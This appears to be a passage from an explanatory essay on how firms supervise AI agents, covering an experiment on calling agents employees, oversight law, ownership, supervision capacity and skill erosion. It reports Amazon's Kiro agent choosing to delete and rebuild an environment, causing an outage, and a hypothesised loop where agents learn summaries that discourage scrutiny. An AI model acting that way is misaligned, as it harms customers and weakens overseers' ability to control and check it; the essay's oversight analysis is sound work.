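| Managers at firms that list agents | Author called an AI tool | Author called an AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
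| Share of errors caught | 37% | About 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when asking could cost them | 50% | About 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | About 27% |

The right-hand column adds the estimated effect to the average for the tool group. The accuracy score fell by 16% and requests for another reviewer rose by 44%.

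The researchers' explanation is that managers treat a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as somebody else's. One manager told them that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass reports that another manager described an agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, colleagues asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

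Managers may have requested another reviewer more often because it was usually the right choice, rather than to pass the buck. Those who had caught fewer than half of the errors gained lottery-style tickets for asking, while those who had caught more lost tickets for asking. Most had caught fewer than half. By the draft's own measure, the employee label made these managers' decisions about further review match their performance about 17 percentage points more often. Wiles is more critical, telling HCAMag in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road". Whatever the managers' motive, a second reviewer spends time on errors that the first should have caught.

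The result deserves moderate confidence. If the 23% share held among the 813, the critical group contained about 190 people, or about 60 per label. The differences in accuracy and requests for review are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the shifts in responsibility are significant only at the 10% level. Managers also weren't randomly assigned to firms that list agents. Those firms tend to be larger, and the managers from them were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI, and none of them explained the pattern. They registered the experiment in advance, but the public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention a split by organisation chart, and the full analysis plan is private.

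Managers working under time pressure caught only about 41% of the errors, even when the author was a plain tool. A firm worried about the quality of its reviews has more to gain from raising that rate than from changing an agent's name.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests a seemingly opposite hypothesis, that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when paired with an AI system than with a human colleague. Participants imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Both ideas could be right. Someone working with software may feel that nobody else is there to take the blame, and giving the software a name and a job title may weaken that feeling. In Wiles and colleagues' study, managers on average assigned themselves slightly more of the responsibility for a tool's drafts (59%) than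 for a human employee's (about 56%), but that difference could be due to chance.

### Why one article says 18%

These results come from a draft dated 13 March 2026 and marked preliminary. HCAMag describes a July version, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, that still puts the fall at about 16%. But *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and other members of the same team, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors, according to a summary by their employer, Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

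The two figures probably measure different things. The 16% is the fall in F1, a score that combines the share of errors a manager caught (recall) with the share of her flags that marked real errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BCG's summary doesn't explain how it calculated the 18% figure for "fewer errors identified." The phrase seems to describe only recall, the share of errors a manager catches, rather than F1, which also falls when she flags correct work. In the March draft, recall fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a drop of about 19%. The most likely explanation is that a small change in the sample or the statistical adjustments turned that into 18%.

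BCG's summary also omits that the effect appeared only at firms that already list agents, although its other figures (9 points less responsibility for the individual, 8 more for the AI) match the draft's results for those firms. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* goes further, applying the 16% to managers in general and adding that the same managers readily took responsibility for human employees' mistakes. But in the March draft, each manager saw only one label, and those who reviewed a human employee's work assigned themselves no more of the responsibility. They mostly shifted it from the AI system to their team.

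### Why firms name their agents

Managers hoped people would accept AI more readily if it had human traits or a place on the organization chart, Kropp told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). Confluence (2026), a newsletter by consultants, describes the motive as largely symbolic, because firms can use an entry on the chart to show staff how central agents are to the team.

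The experiment found no sign that the label makes people more eager to adopt AI. This was a weak test, because about 90% of the managers who read about a tool already wanted to adopt AI, which left the label little room to raise the figure.

A better reason to treat agents like employees is that employers already have useful ways of managing people. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while people stay responsible for oversight and risk. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and technology at ICAEW, suggests access controls, line management and even performance reviews, though he warns against simply copying the way firms manage people.

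A firm can adopt all of these habits without giving the software a human name. It can write a job description for "the invoice-matching software", review its error rate every month and name a person responsible for it. The chart would then list the finance manager, with the software as something she runs. That keeps the clarity Fuller wants and avoids suggesting that software called Kevin will answer for the mistakes.

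### Amazon, Kiro and the misconfigured role

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, let the company's programming agent, Kiro, try to fix a problem by itself. For 13 hours, the agent's work disrupted a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs, according to a February 2026 *Financial Times* report that ICAEW summarises. The newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it.

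Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It wrote that the problem "stemmed from a misconfigured role", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program uses. Amazon was therefore blaming the permissions, while the newspaper's story was mainly about the agent.

Neither explanation is complete, because the outage required both a role wide enough to permit the deletion and an agent that would attempt it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment when somebody tells it to, while Kiro chose the deletion as a way to solve a problem. Whether the AI was incidental depends on how often people with that access would make the same choice, which a single outage can't show.

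Amazon should answer to its customers for the outage whichever version is correct, because it built the agent, put it to work and controlled the access. It also sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer the version about access.

Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing the next outage because the company can narrow a role's permissions quickly, while making an agent's judgment reliable is slow and uncertain. Amazon also said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so a second person now has to agree.

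Blaming a "misconfigured role" can easily turn into blaming the engineer, but whether the engineer deserves blame depends on who set up the role and whether the engineer could see how much it allowed. At PocketOS, Crane similarly didn't know that a token for web domains could also delete storage. If Amazon's settings were confusing enough to hide what the role allowed, the engineer had formal control but little power to prevent the outage.

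### What a supervisor must have

A firm that wants the finance manager to answer for the agent's payments has to give her the means to prevent bad ones.

She needs to be competent at the work, because somebody who doesn't know what the firm buys can't tell when an order mixes up desks and chairs. She also needs training on this particular agent. She would learn more about how it behaves from an hour with old packets, including those for the chairs and the duplicate lamps, than from a general course on AI.

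The supervisor needs enough time for the number of checks the firm expects. If the firm wants her to examine 12 packets a day at ten minutes each, it has to take two hours of other work away from her. If it can spare only one hour, it should record that she examines six, and somebody more senior should accept the risk of leaving the other six unchecked.

The supervisor needs to be able to open the order system, the warehouse's records and the agent's trace without asking another department. She also needs the right to refuse a payment or halt the agent, even when that makes the team miss a target.

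Firms are most likely to neglect the last of these, because it reduces their output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which a worker decides how much to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The effort of checking falls on her, while her employer judges her by outcomes. She may check less than her employer would like, even if she is not biased towards trusting machines.

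A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose one packet in 50 is wrong, a wrong payment costs the firm $600, and a quick check takes five minutes of the manager's time, worth $5. If she recognises a wrong packet with probability r when she checks it, each check saves the firm on average

0.02 × $600 × r = $12r

A check is worth making if $12r is more than the $5 it costs, so r must be above about 42%. A manager who catches half of the bad packets she opens should check every packet, since each check saves $6. But if only a quarter of the loss reaches her, through her bonus or her reputation, each check is worth $3r to her, which is at most $3. If she considers only her own costs, she will stop checking, and the firm will lose money it could have saved.

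In the model, tiny differences in ability can also produce very different behaviour. In the simplified version, if the manager bore the whole loss, she would check every packet at r = 0.42, where a check is worth $5.04, and none at r = 0.41, where it is worth $4.92. Real people don't switch so abruptly, but the example suggests why a little training or a slightly faster check can sometimes make a big difference.

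The firm can change the supervisor's incentives. It could exclude held invoices from its late-payment statistics, so that refusing a payment never counts against her. It could also schedule her checks as part of her job and credit her for the errors she catches. If the finance director wants a held payment to go out, the director should be able to release it, but only in writing and by taking responsibility for it. Otherwise, the director could press her to approve the payment and leave her to take the blame.

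Rank can also discourage people from challenging an agent's work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where junior crew have sometimes failed to challenge a captain who was making a mistake. Similarly, a clerk may hesitate to reject the output of an agent that the chief executive has just praised to the whole company. The firm can make it easier for her to object by having a senior person publicly refuse a packet, and by telling her in writing that she doesn't need proof to place a hold.

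### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires builders to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for signs of trouble, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

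These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The list covers screening job applicants but not matching invoices. If the firm reused its agent to rank candidates for the finance team, the finance manager's colleague in human resources would gain legal protections that the finance manager doesn't have.

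The EU has also postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it addresses agents directly and isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. For accountability, it recommends that they allocate responsibilities among the people and companies involved, decide where an agent needs human approval, and check regularly that the oversight still works.

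| What a supervisor needs | EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Singapore's framework, voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | Required | Recommended |
| Time | Only as part of "necessary support" | No set amount, but regular checks on whether oversight works |
| Records | Deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Logging and monitoring |
| Power to refuse or halt | Required in the design, and the supervisor must have authority | Approval at chosen checkpoints |
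| Priority over output targets | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |

A deployer could comply with the wording of Article 26 by appointing a trained manager with authority to stop the agent, then set her a payment target she can meet only by never stopping it. A regulator might decide that her authority wasn't real, but the Act doesn't describe such a case. A deployer that followed Singapore's advice to test whether oversight works would be more likely to discover the problem.

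Gardhouse and colleagues see a further weakness in the Act, which they call the problem of many hands. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, and a third deploys it. The Act gives each of them duties and relies on builders to pass information along. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this still leaves responsibility fragmented, and that agents widen the gaps between what each company knows. Under Article 14, the finance manager is meant to understand her agent's limits, but she can't if its builder never learned them from the company that trained the model.

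### One owner, three departments

The usual remedy for blurred responsibility is to name an accountable owner for each agent. Wiles told HCAMag that "Every agent is owned by a person" who will be held responsible if it does something wrong, and Korn Ferry gives similar advice. The rule works well for an agent with one job and one supervisor. But People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* warns that naming an owner achieves less than firms expect. A manager may have told the agent what result to achieve and left every judgment about the method to the agent.

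The rule is harder to apply when departments share an agent. Suppose the firm extends its invoice agent to chase late orders and update order records for purchasing, and to record deliveries for the warehouse. The finance manager is still the agent's named owner.

A supplier then emails that forty chairs have arrived. They haven't, but the agent relies on the email to record the delivery and to change the order record from desks to chairs. When the invoice comes in, the finance manager checks it against the order and the warehouse receipt, as she should, finds that both match, and signs.

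Her check relied on two records that the agent didn't write. Since the extension, the agent has written both, and she probably didn't know. The warehouse manager had asked for help with data entry, and the head of purchasing had asked for tidier orders. Each request was reasonable, but neither person was responsible for how the two changes together would affect the check on payments.

If the finance manager has to answer for the agent because her name is on it, she takes the blame for two changes she couldn't see. Naming all three managers as joint owners wouldn't help much, because each could assume that another was looking at the whole process. If the IT department took over the agent, the person in charge of its settings wouldn't be able to judge whether the firm owes money for chairs.

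Dividing responsibility by decision works better. Each manager answers for the agent's work in her own department, and one other person answers for what the departments share.

| What goes wrong | Who answers | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends paying an invoice that its records contradict | Finance manager | Refuse the payment |
| The agent changes an order without purchasing's approval | Head of purchasing | Block changes to orders |
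| The agent records goods that never arrived | Warehouse manager | Require a physical count |
| One department's change undermines another's check | Owner of the whole agent | Veto new permissions and instructions |
| A new model version fails in all three departments | Owner of the whole agent | Delay the update and halt everything |

The rule of one named owner still applies in the last two rows, but it covers less than it first seemed to. The owner of the whole agent answers for its permissions, shared instructions and model version, and for the effects of one department's work on another's, but not for every bad packet. She therefore has to see every proposed change before it takes effect and ask which existing checks depend on the record the agent is about to control. Asking this about the warehouse's request would have revealed the danger to payments.

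This owner needs to be senior enough to say no to a department head. The chief operating officer might be suitable, or a finance director with authority over shared systems. The owner also needs a deputy who can veto changes while she is on holiday.

Halting the whole agent over one suspicious payment would leave the warehouse unable to record deliveries. The firm should therefore give each department's work a separate login and stop control, so that each of the three managers can halt her own part immediately. In an emergency, any of them should also be able to halt the whole agent, and its owner should decide when to restart it.

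With separate logins, instructions and stop controls, the firm is already close to running three agents, and splitting the agent completely may be simpler. Each of the three would have one obvious owner. But the warehouse agent would still write the receipts that the finance agent reads, so somebody would have to answer for the connection between them.

Owners also change jobs, and their agents keep running under their names. The firm can set an agent's access to expire a week after its owner leaves unless a successor has accepted the role in writing. Before signing, the successor should see the agent's permissions, its past failures and the time set aside for the role, and should be free to decline.

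## How many agents one person can supervise, and how supervisors keep their skill

Splitting the invoice agent into three gives each part an obvious owner, but one person can still own several agents. The finance manager might soon also have agents for expense claims, refunds and late payments, because an extra agent costs the firm far less than an extra manager. Her span of supervision is the number of agents she can look after while still catching and correcting their failures.

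### The fan-out estimate

People who study robots met this problem first. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The number of robots one person can operate at once is called fan-out, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual estimate:

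fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The fraction is the number of other robots a person can attend to while the first one runs, and the 1 is the first robot.

Suppose each of the manager's agents can work for 20 minutes before she has to review it, and each review takes 5 minutes. She can then supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the estimate falls to 20/15 + 1 ≈ 2.3, or about two. A firm that gives her five agents therefore limits her to five minutes per review, even if nobody discussed that limit.

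### Queues, switching and simultaneous failures

Five agents at five minutes each fill her whole 25-minute cycle, so the estimate holds only if they take turns perfectly. If two need her at the same moment, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The wait depends on how many agents she has. The table uses a standard queueing model in which running times average 20 minutes, review times average 5 minutes, and both vary at random (exponentially).

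| Agents | Average wait for her | Share of her time taken | Agents working at any moment | Revised fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 minutes | 55% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 minutes | 69% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 minutes | 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Of these, only three agents fit within their revised estimate. The fifth agent adds less than half an agent's work, because all five spend more time waiting. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which rules out five agents here. With 15-minute reviews, even two agents would take 72% of her time, and she presumably has other work.

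Switching between agents also takes time. If she needs three minutes to remember what an agent was doing before she can review its work, the original estimate drops from five agents to 3.5, even before counting the time agents wait for her.

The table also assumes that agents need her independently of one another. If an update breaks all five at once, the last one waits 20 minutes if each needs a five-minute look, or an hour if each needs a proper review. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates that ten robots learning manual tasks would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages put no upper limit on how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

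In a simulation where one person supervised four unmanned aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that the longest delays occurred when operators didn't realise an aircraft needed their attention. Including all the waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated version where the person dealt only with exceptions. When the invoice agent matched the chairs to the desk order, it needed the manager's attention but gave no sign of it. A delay like that lasts until someone notices the mistake, which could take months.

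No universal number can replace five. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that users in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* experiment gained little beyond about eight simulated robots, but it found no such plateau in some of its own tasks. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* recommends auditing a manager's "span of complexity", meaning how many agents she has, how autonomous they are and how closely their output is tied to business risk. These are sensible things to assess, but Gartner doesn't explain how to turn them into a limit.

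### The "brain fry" survey

The formula treats the manager's last review of the day as equal to her first. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside asked 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies how working with AI affected them. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it. The rate was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

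Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little. Search Engine Journal reports that people with "brain fry" also scored 11% higher on how often they made minor errors and 39% higher on how often they made major ones. Burnout, a longer-lasting emotional exhaustion, was 15% lower among workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks, but their mental fatigue was no lower. An agent that takes over routine invoices might therefore reduce a manager's burnout without reducing her mental fatigue.

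The survey can't show that supervising AI caused the fatigue or the mistakes. Companies may give more agents to people who are already overworked, and overwork could explain both. Tired people may also find the same amount of oversight more demanding. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that fatigue was higher among employees who thought their company expected more output because of AI, and lower where managers made time for questions about it. Pressure and poor support may therefore explain part of the association between oversight and fatigue.

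Because the question asks whether workers have "ever" had the problem, one bad afternoon counts the same as a daily problem. The definition names AI as the cause, so workers who answer yes are giving their own explanation for being tired. Workers also reported their own errors, and those who felt foggy may have remembered more of them. A 39% higher score on the questionnaire doesn't mean 39% more mistakes.

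"Oversight" also covers more than supervising agents. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high oversight, and contrasts it with an agent that completes administrative tasks. The survey also found that self-reported productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with four or more, but this doesn't set a limit of three agents because the survey counted tools, not agents. To find a limit for agents, researchers could randomly assign people different numbers of them, plant errors in the agents' work and count how many each person caught.

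### Twice the code, fewer comments

Company records at least show what people did without relying on their memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged (added to the product) within twelve months. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

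| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Proposed changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If all these figures share a starting point, then for every 100 changes at the start there were 310 at the end, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

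He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-written, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same place than a new feature. Reviewers also weren't approving AI-written code without checking it. These changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Review may therefore have kept pace, with AI reviewers catching faults that people used to catch.

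But neither the merge rate nor the reversal rate directly measures the quality of review. A lenient reviewer merges more, so the merge rate can stay steady even if standards fall. A change is reversed only if somebody finds the fault. If 2% of merged changes are faulty and people find and reverse half of them, the reversal rate is 1%. It is still 1% if 4% are faulty and people find and reverse only a quarter. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

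The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that review is as good as before. An independent reviewer could help settle this by re-examining a random sample of merged changes from both periods.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents received more comments on average than changes from humans.

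### Does supervising an agent erode the skill it requires?

Reviewers who approve code without comment may also be getting less practice at judging it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this worry, and it concerns industrial plants and aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues apply the worry to AI agents and put it more strongly: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Some of the argument's premises are better supported than others.

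Bainbridge observes that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. The software company partly fits this description, since AI wrote about 90% of its changes by the end. But AI can also bring people back to hands-on work. Managers, many of whom had written little code, increased their output by about 86% when they adopted AI, more than any other group.

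The next premise is that skills fade without use. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator adjusts a plant with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overcorrects. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and build understanding by acting and seeing the results. Some medical evidence supports this. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of colonoscopies, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether those people became worse at judging an essay.

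Some skills fade faster than others. In a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots, Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills had held up fairly well despite years of automation. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, though those who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew had less trouble. After two years with the agent, the finance manager will probably still know how to read an invoice, but she is more likely to forget which suppliers split their orders or what a late delivery record usually means.

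A supervisor also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who steps in only when an alarm sounds has no such preparation. That lack matters less when an agent is processing invoices than when it is flying an aircraft, because the manager can halt the agent and take an hour to read the records. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

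Supervisors also have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Consistent with this, people who approve agents' requests come to read them less carefully. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators seldom have to step in, and when they do, something unusual has gone wrong. She also reports a concern that early automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would lack. The same could happen at the firm with the invoice agent, where the finance manager learned the work by hand but her successor may never have matched an invoice to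 an order.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If builders train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but their paper has no data showing that it has happened.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, which demands more of them. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to expect it to fail. At the software company, the gain in output grew from about 1.5 times after three months with AI to about twice after nine, so developers may well have been learning, but nobody measured whether they also became better at checking.

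On this evidence, the manager's skill will probably fade if she stops doing the underlying work. It is less clear that supervising harms her skill if she keeps practising, and the results from the pilots suggest that active supervision may help preserve it.

### Practice without the agent

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't feasible. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI. The finance manager could process a few invoices by hand every week and compare her decisions with the agent's. She should include some without order numbers, since tidy invoices would give her little practice in the judgement she needs. She could also use her test set of old invoices as a cheap simulator.

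Aviation has long used simulator training, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial of unassisted practice among people who supervise AI agents. Practice also can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies, and finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

### Rotation and breaks

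Rotation moves people between supervising an agent and doing the work themselves, or between different agents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to reduce both fatigue and dependence on AI, along with enforced breaks and shared shifts. They draw these proposals from earlier research and do not report testing them on people who supervise agents.

Supervisors can rotate to keep their skills or to rest their attention, and the two purposes call for different schedules. If each new supervisor needs 15 minutes to catch up, changing every hour uses a quarter of the working time, while changing every 40-hour week uses less than 1%. Weekly rotation is therefore a practical way to keep skills, but it doesn't help someone whose attention fades after half an hour. Breaks and automatic alarms suit that problem better. Rotation also gives the firm a second person who can take over when the supervisor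 is ill.

### Planted errors

Planted errors have better experimental support, though it comes from visual searches. In a study Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, people searching simulated X-ray images of luggage missed weapons far more often when weapons were rare. Short practice sessions with many weapons and immediate feedback improved detection when weapons became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a weapon but no better at telling weapons from harmless objects, so it also brings more false alarms. Airport security uses a related method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

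For the finance manager, this suggests adding a short practice session with many bad invoices and immediate feedback to the occasional fake in her real queue. The fakes alone are a poor measure of her skill, because there are so few of them. If she now catches only half of bad invoices and the firm plants three in a quarter, she will still catch all three one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125).

Bainbridge warns against making the automation itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. The firm should therefore tell the manager after each fake error that a person planted it, so that she doesn't blame the agent for it.

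### A limit on parallel agents

Capping the number of agents that run at once relieves the supervisor immediately, and the lost work is easy to estimate. In the earlier table, going from five agents to three reduces the work they do by about 31% and cuts the average wait from over six minutes to just over two. The evidence for a limit comes mainly from simulated robots and aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell kept the number of aircraft at four throughout, so their capacity figures are predictions from a formula. The right cap for office agents could be higher or lower.

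The firm could find its own limit by starting the manager with two agents and timing how long each waits for her. It could add a third only if the waits stay short and she still catches the bad invoices in her practice sessions, and repeat the test before adding a fourth. Software should enforce the limit by holding new work until she has finished a review.
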